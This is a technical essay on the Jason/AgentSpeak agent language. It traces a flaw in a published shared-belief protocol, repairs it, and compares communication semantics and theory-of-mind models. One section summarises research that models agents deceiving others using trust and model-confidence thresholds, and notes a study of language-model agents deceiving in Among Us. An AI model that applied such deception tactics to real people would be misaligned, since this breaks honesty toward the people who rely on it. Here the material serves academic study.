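The condition on acceptance functions is easy to break by accident. If the commander r2 checked the sender's rank before accepting an achieve, as r3 probably would, it would silently drop a request from the helicopter r1, and r1 would never get an answer. A designer can avoid this by accepting `reachSharedBel` from any team member and keeping the rank check for other goals. In Jason this means overriding the Java method `socAcc`, which *Class Agent* documents. Fairness also has to cover `selectMessage`, the method in the same class that decides which message comes first, because an agent that always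 prefers newer messages might never process a particular tell.

The proof follows the interpreter rule by rule:

1. The interpreter of ag1 selects the event. All three plans are relevant, but only rsb1 is applicable, since ag1 presumably doesn't believe b yet. It adds b[self].
2. The goal comes up again, and now only rsb2 is applicable. Agent ag1 sends the tell, and ag2 gains b[ag1] when it processes the message.
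3. Agent ag1 sends the achieve, which gives ag2 the event `+!reachSharedBel(b,ag1)`.
4. Since the process began in ag1 with just such an event, Vieira and colleagues conclude that "the same sequence of rules will apply to ag2". By symmetry, ag2 gains b[self] and ag1 gains b[ag2].

They add that this can be guaranteed for every possible run only if neither agent has other plans that interfere, for example by deleting b too early.

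### Tracing the belief bases

Steps 1 to 3 are correct. Step 4 is wrong because it compares only the two events and ignores the agents' belief bases. ag1 had heard nothing from ag2 when it took up the goal, whereas ag2 has already processed ag1's tell by the time it does so. The table shows how the labels on b change, assuming that neither agent believes b at the start and that ag2 processes ag1's messages in the order ag1 sent them.

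| What happens | Labels on b in ag1 | Labels on b in ag2 |
|---|---|---|
| ag1 takes up the goal and runs rsb1 | self | none |
| ag1 takes up the goal again and runs rsb2, sending a tell and an achieve | self | none |
| ag2 processes the tell | self | ag1 |
| ag2 processes the achieve and runs rsb1 | self | ag1, self |
| ag2 takes up the goal again and runs rsb3 | self | ag1, self |

The protocol fails in the last row. For ag2 the variable A stands for ag1, so the context of rsb2 is `b[self] & not b[ag1]`. This context is false because ag1's tell has already given ag2 the belief b[ag1]. Plan rsb3 applies instead, and because its body is empty, ag2 never tells ag1 anything. Three of the four required beliefs hold, but ag1, which asked for the shared belief, lacks b[ag2].

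Agent ag1 does not detect the failure. Plan rsb2 ran to its end, so ag1's goal counts as achieved, and the plan that set the goal continues.

Trying again with the same three plans doesn't get the agents out of this state either. If ag1 sets the goal a second time, it still lacks b[ag2], so it runs rsb2 and sends both messages again, and ag2 responds with rsb3 again. If ag2 sets the goal instead, it already has both of its labels and sends nothing.

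Jason's release notes from version 1.2 in 2009 to version 3.3 in 2024 mention no correction to these plans. The fault follows from the 2007 rules as published, and a reader can confirm it by hand using the definition of when a query matches a belief. By default, an agent takes the first message in its queue and handles events first in, first out (Williams, *The Jason Interpreter*, University of Liverpool lecture slides). With those defaults and a platform that delivers messages in order, the run in the table is the normal one.

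### Other starting points

The plans also fail when ag2 already holds b[self] before the protocol begins. The tell adds the label ag1, and when the request arrives, rsb3 applies immediately, so ag1 again receives no message.

In the next case the initiator sends no message. Suppose ag2 once mentioned b to ag1, and ag1 later made its own note of it. Then ag1 holds b[self] and b[ag2]. When one of its plans adopts the goal of sharing b with ag2, rsb3 applies and the goal succeeds immediately. But ag2 may not know that ag1 believes b, because ag1 has never told it. If ag2 has its own note of b, three of the four beliefs hold, and this time the missing one is b[ag1] in ag2. If ag2 knew b only from observation, its belief is labelled percept, so it lacks b[self] as well.

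The outcome is the same if ag1 has heard b from ag2 but made no note of it. Plan rsb1 adds the note, and plan rsb3 handles the second attempt.

All of these failures come from the test `not P[A]` in rsb2, which agents use to decide whether they still need to speak, even though it only checks whether they have been spoken to.

### When the published plans succeed

The plans do work when ag2 selects rsb2 before it processes ag1's tell. An interpreter checks a plan's context only when it selects the plan, so ag2 will send its own tell whatever arrives in the meantime.

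Suppose a plan in each agent sets the goal at about the same moment, and each agent chooses rsb2 before the other's tell arrives. Each sends a tell and an achieve. Both tells add the belief to the receiver's belief base, but each achieve only triggers rsb3. The agents reach the full state with four messages, of which the two achieves are redundant.

It also happens when the achieve overtakes the tell by a wide enough margin, which can be worked out from the rules. Suppose ag2 has nothing else to do and doesn't yet believe b.

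- In the cycle that processes the achieve, ag2 selects rsb1 and adds b[self].
- In the next cycle, it executes the second step of rsb1, which sets the goal again.
- In the third cycle, it selects the event for that goal and checks the contexts. If it has processed the tell by now, including at the start of this same cycle, rsb2 is blocked.

The tell must therefore come at least three cycles after the achieve. If ag2 already had its own note, one cycle would be enough, since rsb2 would be applicable as soon as the request arrived.

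Swapping the two lines of rsb2, so that the achieve is sent before the tell, creates a race instead of fixing the problem. If ag2 processes the two messages in consecutive cycles and didn't already believe b, the tell still arrives too early. The swapped version would pass a test if ag2 already believed b or if ag1 ran much more slowly than ag2, and fail later.

Proposition 1 seems to claim that every run leads to the shared belief. Vieira and colleagues write that both agents eventually will hold the four beliefs, and they assume fairness, which matters only for a claim about every run. The only obstacle they mention is interference from other plans, and the run in the table has no interfering plans. One could also read the proposition as claiming only that some run leads to the shared belief, because its title uses the word "reachability" and the 2007 rules treat an outbox as a set, so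 they don't fix the order in which messages leave. That weaker claim is true, since the achieve may overtake the tell.

### Recording what an agent has told

An agent needs a record of its own messages to tell whether it still has to send one. Vieira and colleagues use such a record in their next example, where an agent repeatedly perceives that agent A needs to carry out some goal G. The first time, it adds the note `delegatedTo(G,A)` and then sends A the request. Because of the note, it doesn't send the request again each time the need recurs. Agent A reports back with `agreedToDo(G)` and later `finishedDoing(G)`, and on the second report the first agent deletes its notes.

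The same device repairs the shared-belief plans. Plan rsb1 stays as it is, and the other two test a note `told(P,A)` where they used to test P[A]:

```
rsb2 (repaired)
+!reachSharedBel(P,A) : P[self] & not told(P,A)
   <- +told(P,A);
      .send(A,tell,P);
      .send(A,achieve,reachSharedBel(P,me)).

rsb3 (repaired)
+!reachSharedBel(P,A) : P[self] & told(P,A)
   <- true.
```

Here is the run that failed before, with the same start and the same order of messages.

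| What happens | ag1 holds | ag2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| ag1 runs rsb1, then rsb2, and sends messages 1 (tell) and 2 (achieve) | b[self], told(b,ag2) | nothing |
| ag2 processes message 1 | b[self], told(b,ag2) | b[ag1] |
| ag2 processes message 2, runs rsb1, then rsb2, and sends messages 3 (tell) and 4 (achieve) | b[self], told(b,ag2) | b[ag1], b[self], told(b,ag1) |
| ag1 processes message 3 | b[self], b[ag2], told(b,ag2) | b[ag1], b[self], told(b,ag1) |
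| ag1 processes message 4 and runs rsb3 | no change | no change |

The full state holds after the third message, and the fourth is the redundant achieve that Vieira and colleagues expected. Agent ag1 makes the note before the two sends because ag2's request could arrive while ag1 is still running the plan. Without the note, ag1 would run rsb2 again.

With this change, the symmetry argument in step 4 of the proof works. A tell from the partner changes only the partner's label on b, and none of the three contexts now tests that label, so the tell can't affect which plan an agent chooses. Suppose that messages arrive, acceptance functions accept them, selection is fair, no plan deletes b or the notes, and each `told` note present at the start is there only if the agent really has sent that tell. Then any agent that takes up the goal eventually has b[self] and has sent its tell. Since ag1 takes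 up the goal, ag2 receives a tell and, unless ag1 had already sent both messages, a request. The request makes ag2 take up the goal too, and ag1 receives a tell in return. The order of the messages doesn't matter. Labels only accumulate, so at some moment all four are present together.

The repaired plans also work from the starting states in which the old ones failed. If ag1 holds b[self] and b[ag2] but has never told ag2, it has no note, so it runs rsb2 and tells ag2. If two of ag1's plans set the goal at nearly the same time, ag1 may select rsb2 for both before either instance has made the note. The duplicate tell then adds nothing to ag2's belief base.

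A `told` note records that an agent has sent a message. The note remains even if the message gets lost or the partner's acceptance function rejects it, so those failures need separate measures. It also provides the record of the agent's own message that Nguyen and Wobcke's test for mutual belief requires.

Programmers have to build this bookkeeping themselves. Baldoni, Christie and colleagues point out in *Jason+BSPL* that Jason supports sending and receiving messages but not programming agents from a protocol. Each agent therefore has to work out from its own beliefs how far a conversation has got, and a plan that tests the wrong belief will misjudge it.

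A programmer who gives up the symmetry can do without the note and save a message:

```
+!shareWith(P,A)
   <- +P;
      .send(A,tell,P);
      .send(A,achieve,confirm(P,me)).

+!confirm(P,A)
   <- +P;
      .send(A,tell,P).
```

Agent ag1 starts with `!shareWith(b,ag2)`, and ag2 answers the request `confirm(b,ag1)` with a single tell, which makes three messages in all. If both agents start at the same time, each sends three messages. An agent that sets the goal twice repeats the whole exchange. Two messages, or even one, can be enough if an agent may draw conclusions from the mere fact that its partner sent a request, which depends on what a message implies about its sender.

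Another design drops the achieve and has the receiver react to the tell itself. Bordini and Hübner give an example in an auction program in the Jason manual. Agent ag3 proposes an alliance by telling ag2 `alliance(ag3,ag2)`. The new belief triggers a plan in ag2 that tells ag3 what ag2 normally bids and then tells it `alliance(ag3,ag2)` in return. Each agent's belief then has the other's label but not its own, because no plan makes a note. The program therefore supplies the other agent's label, which the published rsb plans leave out, but lacks the agent's own label, which they get right. The exchange ends because ag3 has no plan that reacts to the returned belief. If both agents had such a plan, they would answer each other forever under the 2007 rules, which raise an event for every accepted tell.

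### Waiting for the reply

The repaired plans bring about the shared belief eventually, which may be later than the plan that asked for it assumes. Suppose robot r3 must share `clear(stairwell)` with r2 before it climbs the stairs:

```
+!climb
   <- !reachSharedBel(clear(stairwell),r2);
      go_up.
```

Since neither message makes r3 wait, rsb2 is finished once r3 has sent the achieve. The interpreter removes the completed goals from the intention, and in the next cycle r3 can start climbing the stairs, even though its request may still be in r2's inbox. Even an idle r2 needs four cycles to answer. It adds its own note in the cycle that processes the request, sets the goal again in the second, makes its `told` note in the third, and sends its tell in the fourth. A commander with a full inbox will take longer.

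Jason's action `.wait` suspends an intention until a condition holds. The waiting belongs in a separate plan, written here in Jason's notation, so that requests from other agents can go on using `reachSharedBel` directly:

```
+!confirmSharedBel(P,A)
   <- !reachSharedBel(P,A);
      .wait(P[source(self),source(A)], 5000).
```

If r3's plan sets the goal `!confirmSharedBel(clear(stairwell),r2)` instead of the original one, r3 goes up only after it holds the belief with both labels. The number in the wait is a time limit of five seconds. According to Jason's documentation page *Class wait*, a wait fails if its time limit runs out first. If the wait has a third argument, a variable that receives the elapsed time, it doesn't fail and the plan continues. With that form, the next step would have to check the belief, because otherwise r3 would climb whether or not r2 had answered.

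`.wait` can also wait for an event, such as `{+b(1)}`, but a condition is safer here. If r2's answer arrives before the wait begins, the event has already passed, but the belief is still in the belief base. Jason has accepted conditions in `.wait` since version 1.3.10b, from 2013. The same version introduced deadlines on goals, such as `!g[hard_deadline(3000)]`, which raises a failure event if the goal takes more than three seconds. A deadline on `reachSharedBel` would achieve nothing, because that goal finishes as soon as it has sent its messages. A deadline on `confirmSharedBel` could replace the time limit inside the wait.

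Only this intention is suspended while r3 waits. The robot can still process messages and work on its other intentions, including the one that handles r2's returning request. The wait must come after both the tell and the achieve, because the partner has no reason to reply to the tell alone.

If the wait times out, the plan fails and Jason raises the event `-!confirmSharedBel(P,A)`, which the programmer can handle with a recovery plan. The simplest recovery plan, according to Williams, sets the failed goal again. In this protocol, that would only make r3 wait another five seconds, because its `told` note stops it from sending anything. To let r3 send its message again, the recovery plan must first delete the note with `-told(P,A)`. Even then, if r2 has already answered and its answer was lost, r2 won't answer again, because it has its own note. The cautious response is for r3 to treat the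 stairwell as not agreed on and stay where it is.

The wait can end too early because labels have no dates. If r2 told r3 ten minutes ago that the stairwell was clear, r3 already has the label, so the wait ends immediately, possibly before r2 has processed r3's tell. The condition guarantees only r3's two beliefs, and r3 cannot check the other two from its own belief base.

Replacing the wait with an `askOne` question would be simpler, since `askOne` can make the sender wait for the answer, but it would not show whether r2 has adopted the belief. The interpreter answers such questions from the belief base, without using any plan. By then r3's own tell has put `clear(stairwell)` into r2's belief base, so r2 will answer yes even if it has not adopted the belief.

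### Believing because another agent asked

Even after the repair, plan rsb1 makes an agent believe b because some agent wants the belief shared. In the runs traced above, neither agent had any reason to believe b at the start, but both believe it at the end. A plan in ag1 set a goal, rsb1 responded by adding b as a note, and ag2 did the same on request. If b is `clear(stairwell)`, both robots end up believing that the stairs are clear, although neither has checked.

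For the initiator, a stricter context solves the problem. If rsb1 requires `P & not P[self]`, it applies only when the agent already believes P from some source. A helicopter that has seen the fire holds the belief with the label percept and may add its own note, which the definition of shared belief requires. An agent with no evidence has no applicable plan, and in Jason its goal fails. For the receiver, ag1's tell is now the source that allows the note. Message order therefore matters again, because if the request arrives before the tell, the receiver has no belief to adopt and the request fails. A recovery plan in the receiver could wait for the tell and try again.

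ag2 still accepts b on ag1's word, even against its own observations. A tell by itself only adds b[ag1], which ag2's plans can treat as hearsay. Plan rsb1 then adds b[self], which remains even if ag1 later withdraws its statement. rsb1 also makes one report look like several. A plan that requires two sources, such as `b[self,ag1]`, now succeeds in ag2 on ag1's report alone. If both agents pass b on to a third, the third holds `b[ag1,ag2]`, the pattern that Vieira and colleagues use for two independent witnesses. Agents that run this protocol should therefore not count the self label as separate evidence.

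The designer can also let an agent refuse. In their delegation example, Vieira and colleagues give the receiving agent one plan for requests it can take on and another, with a different context, that replies `cannotDo(G)`. They leave it to the programmer to decide how far an agent should trust what others tell it. For shared beliefs, the refusal can state the opposite belief, using Jason's strong negation:

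```
contrary(P) :- ~P[source(percept)] | ~P[source(self)].
contrary(clear(X)) :- blocked(X)[source(percept)].

@refuse
+!reachSharedBel(P,A) : contrary(P)
   <- .send(A,tell,~P).

@adopt
+!reachSharedBel(P,A) : P & not P[source(self)]
   <- +P;
      !reachSharedBel(P,A).
```

The first two lines are rules, which Jason allows in a belief base alongside plain facts. The first is general and finds evidence against P in the agent's own observations and notes. The second covers evidence that has a different name, since the interpreter can't infer that a blocked stairwell is not clear. The plan `refuse` has to come before the others in the program because Jason by default picks the first applicable plan. The general rule excludes what other agents have said. If it didn't, an agent that had received a refusal would believe `~P` because its partner said so, and the next time it took up the goal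 it would tell its partner `~P`, even though it had noted P itself.

A refusal reaches ag1 as `~b[source(ag2)]`. Agent ag1 can avoid waiting for the full time limit by waiting for either answer, `P[source(A)] | ~P[source(A)]`, and then testing which one arrived.

The guard keeps b[self] out of ag2's belief base, but b[ag1] is already there, because the tell came before the request. Agent ag2 now holds both b on ag1's word and ~b from its own sensors, and any of its plans with plain `b` in the context still applies. In *Plan-belief Revision in Jason*, Jensen and Villadsen start from this kind of case, in which agents of unknown reliability share information and their belief bases become inconsistent, and extend an earlier method for revising the base until it is consistent again. A designer who doesn't want automatic revision can write `b[source(self)]` in the contexts of plans where an error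 would be dangerous, so that those plans ignore anything the agent has heard but not adopted. This works only if `adopt` is the only plan that turns hearsay into a note and its context is strict enough for the danger. The guard also checks the evidence only once, at the time of the request. If ag2 adopts b and sees smoke in the stairwell a minute later, b[self] stays in its belief base until some other plan removes it.

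## Judging what a message reveals about the other agent's beliefs

When robot r2 tells r3 that the stairwell is clear, r3's new belief carries a label naming r2 as its source. The shared-belief plans take this label to mean that r2 believes the stairwell is clear. But the label records only that r2 sent the message, so this inference about r2's belief can be wrong even when the network works perfectly.

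### From "r2 told me" to "r2 believes"

Smith and Cohen set out what the inference needs in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*. They define an assertion of p as an attempt to make the hearer believe that the speaker believed p just before speaking. They also assume that agents are sincere, meaning that an agent who wants another to believe something wants the other to know it. Since nobody can know a falsehood, a sincere agent never wants another agent to believe one.

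1. Agent x asserts p to agent y, and both know that this has happened.
2. By the definition of an assertion, x wanted y to believe that x believed p.
3. By sincerity, x wanted y to know that x believed p.
4. Only truths can be known, so x's goal included that x did believe p.
5. In this logic, an agent's goals must fit its beliefs, and agents are right about what they themselves believe. So x believed p.

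The conclusion is about what x believed just before the message. To conclude that x believes p now, Smith and Cohen also assume that beliefs persist by default and that the message does not make its own content false. (If r3 tells r2 "you have heard nothing from me today", sending the message makes it false.) They also start from mutual knowledge, in the sense of the endless hierarchy, that the assertion took place. The theorem derives a hierarchy about a belief from this hierarchy about a message, but it cannot create a hierarchy from scratch.

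A sincere speaker can still be wrong, as when a robot reports a false reading from a faulty smoke detector. To attribute the reported belief to r2, r3 needs to assume only that r2 is sincere and still holds it. To adopt the belief itself, r3 must also assume that r2 is competent to judge stairwells. A designer can therefore let r3 record what r2 believes without letting it act on that belief.

AgentSpeak does not enforce sincerity. In the 2007 rules, the step `.send(r3,tell,clear(stairwell))` puts the message in the outbox whatever the sender's belief base contains, so r2 can send it even if it believes `~clear(stairwell)`. Sincerity depends on the plans. The repaired protocol is sincere because the plan that sends the tell requires `P[self]` in its context. An engineer can check the rest of a program by reading every plan that contains a tell and asking whether its context or an earlier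 step guarantees that the sender believes the content. Even then, another intention may delete the belief before the message is sent.

An answer to an ask-if question is better evidence in that no plan can make it false, but it may only repeat what the asker told the other agent earlier.

### Two ways to define a tell

In Labrou and Finin's 1994 definition of KQML's tell, as Vieira and colleagues reproduce it, the sender must believe X and know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes X. The receiver must intend to find out. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes X, and the sender knows that the receiver knows this.

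Under these conditions, a KQML tell is stronger than one would expect because it creates three levels of nested belief on the sender's side, which in practice would require some kind of acknowledgement. It is also weaker because it does not guarantee that the receiver comes to believe X, so a shared belief still requires a tell in each direction. The condition on the receiver's wishes also excludes the helicopter's unprompted fire report, unless r1 can assume that a commander always wants such news.

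FIPA's standard of 2002 defines its closest equivalent, inform, by a condition that must hold before agent s may send φ to agent r:

B_s φ ∧ ¬B_s(Bif_r φ ∨ Uif_r φ).

Bif_r φ means that the receiver r believes either φ or its negation, and Uif_r φ means that r thinks one of them more likely without being sure. The sender s must believe φ and must not believe that r already has an opinion about it. The intended effect is that r believes φ, but the standard does not guarantee this, because it depends on whether r trusts s.

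| | KQML tell | FIPA inform | AgentSpeak tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, before | Believes X and knows that the receiver wants to know this | Believes X and does not think that the receiver has an opinion on X | No condition |
| Receiver, before | Intends to know whether the sender believes X | No condition | Acceptance function returns true |
| Receiver, after | Knows that the sender believes X | Believes X, if it trusts the sender | Stores X with the sender's label |
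| Sender, after | Knows that the receiver knows | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing stored |

The FIPA condition can forbid the message that completes the protocol for shared belief. Suppose ag1 has informed ag2 of b. Agent ag2 may now believe that ag1 believes b, and hence that ag1 has an opinion on b. In that case, the condition forbids ag2 to inform ag1 of b. The protocol's final message is a returning tell of b, which Jason agents on the JADE platform send as an inform. To comply, ag2 would have to send the content "ag2 believes b" instead of b. In practice the message goes through, because neither Jason nor JADE tests the condition.

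### Whether anyone can check

In 1998 Michael Wooldridge posed the conformance problem of deciding whether a program respects the defined meaning of its message language whenever it communicates. Nobody can test this for an arbitrary program, so nobody can test whether one meets KQML's conditions. Only the syntax of a program's messages is easy to check.

Singh (1998) proposed a more radical change, moving the meaning of messages from the individual agent to the interaction between agents. A tell then creates a public commitment, so anyone who sees the message can say what the sender has committed itself to. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) repeats the objection to mental conditions, which it calls unsuited to autonomous agents with hidden internals. It illustrates public meaning with a football referee, who makes something a foul by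 saying "foul", whatever the referee privately thinks, whereas a player who says the same changes nothing. Singh's course slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018) add that KQML presupposes agents that are cooperative, sincere and credulous.

Wooldridge also co-wrote the 2007 rules, which answer the objection for engineers, because they can inspect an AgentSpeak agent's belief base. This doesn't help r3, which cannot inspect r2's belief base while the stairwell is filling with smoke. It also doesn't cover an agent written in another language that joins the system through JADE.

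Agent r3 could therefore identify r2's commitments from the messages it has received, but it would need to know r2's beliefs to predict what r2 will do. A robot that has publicly committed to the claim that the stairs are clear may still take the long way round because its plans depend on a different belief.

### Agents that record what others believe

In *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication*, Panisson and colleagues (2018) made the inference part of the interpreter. Besides its stores of beliefs and plans, each agent has a third store, a theory of mind, which holds its beliefs about other agents' beliefs and desires. Each message updates both the sender's and the receiver's theory of mind. Below, Bel_r(φ) denotes the entry "r believes φ" and Des_r(φ) the entry "r desires φ".

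| Message from s to r | What s records on sending | What r records on receipt |
|---|---|---|
| tell φ | Bel_r(φ) | φ with the label s, and Bel_s(φ) |
| achieve φ | Des_r(φ) | Des_s(φ), and the event `+!φ` |
| ask-if φ | Bel_r(Des_s(φ)) | Des_s(φ) |

The third row already contains a nested belief: after a question, the sender believes that the receiver believes that the sender wants to know.

In Jason the entries are ordinary beliefs such as `believes(r2,clear(stairwell))`, so plans can test them and react to them. In an example from Panisson and colleagues, a professor, John, asks his student Bob to read a paper. Bob's plan for that goal applies only if he believes that his supervisor wants him to read it, which the plan's context checks with `desires(Sup,read(Ag,Paper))` and `supervisor(Sup,Ag)`. Under the 2007 rules an achieve message does not record who wanted what, so the plan would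 have no such belief to check.

Every entry can also carry a label, γ, for how certain it is. The designer must supply two functions that make the predictions. One runs when an agent sends a message and estimates whether the receiver will believe the content, and the other runs when an agent receives a message and estimates whether the sender believes it. All the difficulty of the inference is in these functions, which Panisson and colleagues leave unspecified because they depend on the application.

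In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) proposes as a general principle that an agent with no evidence about another should use its own reasoning to simulate it. An AgentSpeak agent can predict whether a receiver will accept a message by running its own acceptance function on the message before sending it, as if it were the receiver. This prediction is good if all the agents run the same program, but poor if the sender is a commander with stricter rules than its subordinates.

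### Whether one message is enough

With these records, Panisson and colleagues redefine shared belief. Agent ag1 shares φ with ag2 when

φ ∧ Bel_ag2(φ)

holds in ag1's own stores, with enough certainty in the second part. They then show that, without uncertainty, one message is enough. The proof takes two lines. Agent ag1 believes φ and sends a tell, and the sending rule makes it record that ag2 believes φ. By the new definition, ag1 has reached the shared belief. Agents without a theory of mind need at least two messages, a tell in each direction.

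The proof is valid, but tracing a single tell of b shows that the saving depends on what the definition leaves out.

| Moment | ag1 | ag2 |
|---|---|---|
| ag1 has sent the tell | Believes b and records that ag2 does: definition met | Nothing yet |
| ag2 has accepted it | No change | Has b with the label ag1 and records that ag1 believes b: definition met |
| Alternatively, the tell is lost or ag2's acceptance function rejects it | Definition still met | Nothing |

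In the second row, the agents have reached the two-level state, provided that b counts as ag2's own belief when ag2 holds it on ag1's word. The published plans also require ag2 to keep its own note of b, which survives if ag1 takes its statement back. In the third row, ag1 has a "shared" belief that no other agent shares, like the helicopter that flies to the battlefield alone. Its stores are the same as in the successful case. The definition describes only one agent's view, so an agent can satisfy it by sending a message that reaches nobody.

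Panisson and colleagues state the assumptions that rule this out: the agents cooperate, they trust each other, and the network delivers every message. Granted those, an agent needs no new semantics to save the messages. The repaired plans already make ag1 note `told(b,ag2)`, and one rule in its belief base draws the same conclusion:

```
believes(A,P) :- told(P,A).
```

The comparison with the older method is also uneven. Panisson and colleagues restate the 2007 definition for one agent, as a belief labelled with both self and the partner. An agent that already holds the belief with the label self meets this definition after one tell from the partner. The count of two tells is right only if both agents must meet the definition, a requirement that the new definition drops.

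Two messages are possible without assuming that ag2 received and believed anything, if the plans let ag2 draw a conclusion from a request:

```
+!shareWith(P,A)
   <- +P;
      .send(A,achieve,confirm(P,me)).

+!confirm(P,A)
   <- +P;
      +believes(A,P);
      .send(A,tell,P).
```

Agent ag1 sends only the request. Agent ag2 infers that ag1 believes b because the only plan that sends `confirm` adds the belief first. Agent ag2 then adopts b and tells ag1 that it has. This works as long as both agents run these plans, since an achieve message by itself reveals only a desire.

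| Design | Messages | Why ag1 thinks that ag2 believes b |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired symmetric plans | 4 | ag2 said so |
| Separate plan for confirming | 3 | ag2 said so |
| Request only, as above | 2 | ag2 said so |
| Prediction on sending | 1 | ag1 said so to ag2 |

The last design suits cases in which a wrong guess does little harm. A record that r2 has probably heard the fire report is enough reason for r1 to stop repeating it every few seconds, but not for r3 to climb the stairs, where a wrong guess could do more harm.

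### Attaching certainty

Also in 2018, the same group filled in the label γ, in a model led by Ştefan Sarkadi. When an agent sends a tell, it labels its prediction with α, the reliability of the channel. When an agent receives one, it labels its record with β, its trust in the sender. Each label also carries the time, t. An agent keeps all its entries about the same belief. If there are n of them with values v₁ to vₙ, its certainty is

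P = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n + λn, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1.

The constant λ is a bonus for each further piece of evidence. Agent ag1 counts b as shared with ag2 when it believes b and its certainty that ag2 believes b is at least a chosen threshold χ.

In the worked example, a student, Bob, tells another student, Alice, a definition over a channel with α = 0.9, and Alice trusts Bob with β = 0.8. The bonus λ is 0.1 and the threshold χ is 1, so only full certainty meets it. Bob can then either repeat the tell, for two messages in all, or ask Alice for the definition and wait for her answer, for three.

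| After | Bob's certainty about Alice | Alice's certainty about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| One tell from Bob | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| A second tell from Bob | 0.9 + 0.2, capped at 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Alternatively, Bob's question and Alice's answer | 0.85 + 0.2, capped at 1 | 0.85 + 0.2, capped at 1 |

The published example omits the first row and describes Bob as still uncertain after one message. According to the formula, he is already fully certain at that point, and only Alice needs the second message.

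If a channel loses one message in ten at random, the chance that at least one of two tells arrives is 0.99, and no number of repetitions makes it 1. The formula does reach 1, because its bonus for repetition grows without limit. Sarkadi and colleagues present it as a result that agents who keep repeating themselves eventually share the belief whenever λ is positive. But this happens at any level of trust. An agent that trusts a sender at only 0.1 becomes fully certain of its sincerity after nine identical tells. Repetition is good evidence that a message got through but almost no evidence that a liar has turned honest, so the formula should not use the same bonus for both.

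Bob's number also leaves out the chance that Alice receives his tell but doesn't accept his word, in which case the tell doesn't make her believe the definition. If she accepts his word with probability 0.8, Bob's estimate after one message should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The formula also ignores the times on the labels. Sarkadi and colleagues justify this by noting that a definition doesn't change, but the state of a stairwell does.

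The values are more convincing as a basis for choosing between agents than as a test of whether a belief is shared. In the same model, John must assign tasks to students who may refuse. If he has evidence that a student wants a task, he uses the value attached to that evidence. Otherwise he multiplies his certainty that the student likes the kind of work by his certainty that the student knows each subject. For reviewing a paper on knowledge representation, Bob scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and Nick 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so John asks Bob. John needs only a ranking, so he loses little if the values are somewhat off. He also needs only his own view of the students, not a shared belief.

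### Insincere tells

The discussion so far assumes that agents are sincere. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. They define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal, and they distinguish it from lying. The deceiver, Donald, needs a model of his target, Ivan. For each answer he might give, Donald supposes that Ivan believes it, adds it to what he thinks Ivan already believes, and works out what Ivan would conclude. If that is the conclusion he wants, he estimates his chance of success by multiplying how much he thinks Ivan trusts him by how confident he is in his model of Ivan.

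A cautious Donald goes ahead only if the product of the trust and model values is at least 0.75, while a reckless Donald needs only 0.25. If trust is 0.6 and the model value is 0.5, the product is 0.3, so only the reckless Donald tries. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical Ivan only if it is at least 0.75. When Ivan distrusts Donald, he concludes the opposite of what Donald tells him. This rule is risky for a real agent, because a Donald who knows about it can mislead Ivan by telling the truth.

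If Donald successfully lies to Ivan, Ivan has the belief, perhaps his own note of it, and a record that Donald believes it too, so he meets the one-sided definition of shared belief. Donald knows what Ivan believes but does not believe it himself. An engineer who prints both belief bases would see that Donald's own label is missing. Ivan cannot see this, and a confirmation from Donald would only be another message from the same source.

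A third agent can help an agent judge what another believes. *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, by da Silva, Rocha and colleagues, describes agents that share their models of others, so that an agent's view of someone's state of mind can rest on several lines of evidence. The agents run on JaCaMo, a platform that includes Jason, and the case study concerns detecting stress in people. However, if ag3 learned what ag2 believes from the same tell message that ag1 received, its report gives ag1 no new evidence.

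### Models of other agents in 2025 and 2026

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that BDI has a well-defined and widely adopted architecture but theory of mind has no comparable architecture or programming language, and that researchers build what they need from existing tools. Cuzzolin takes up an argument, made about people working with AI, that agents need at least second-order models, which cover both what the other believes and what the other believes about them. Shared belief as defined here requires one level less of each agent, since neither has to record the other's beliefs about its own beliefs.

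Several recent systems do represent nested beliefs. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) has language-model agents track the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person they talk to, and represents confidence separately from belief, much as γ does. Its example of a second-order belief is Bob thinking that Alice believes that Bob likes football. Singh and Wooldridge's objection applies fully to such agents, because a language model has no belief base in which a formula is either present or absent. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing the deception game Among Us, therefore works from the agents' written output, which it sorts into the categories of speech act theory.

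Other designs keep the beliefs in an explicit store. *BeliefNest* (2025) is an open-source simulator for embodied agents that work together, and *The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) keeps the beliefs of several observers in a single symbolic structure. Both passed false-belief tasks. In the best known of these, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The system must predict that Sally will look in the basket, which requires keeping her belief separate from its own.

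The lattice took 7.60 milliseconds with all its parts. It took 1.01 milliseconds without the part that passes beliefs from one observer's view to another, but then it could not reason about those beliefs at all. For each task, though, the researchers chose each observer's starting beliefs, including Sally's. The test therefore does not cover r3's problem, which is to decide from a message what r2 believes.

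## Coping with lost, delayed and reordered messages

The proof that the repaired plans produce a shared belief assumed that every message arrives. But in a burning building, some radio messages get lost, arrive late or arrive out of order. The sender usually can't tell which of these has happened, and this uncertainty limits what two agents can come to believe about each other.

### The coordinated attack

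Jim Gray posed the classic version of the problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above an enemy-held valley. If both attack at the same time they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured. The question is how long the generals need to arrange an attack if the messenger happens to get through every time.

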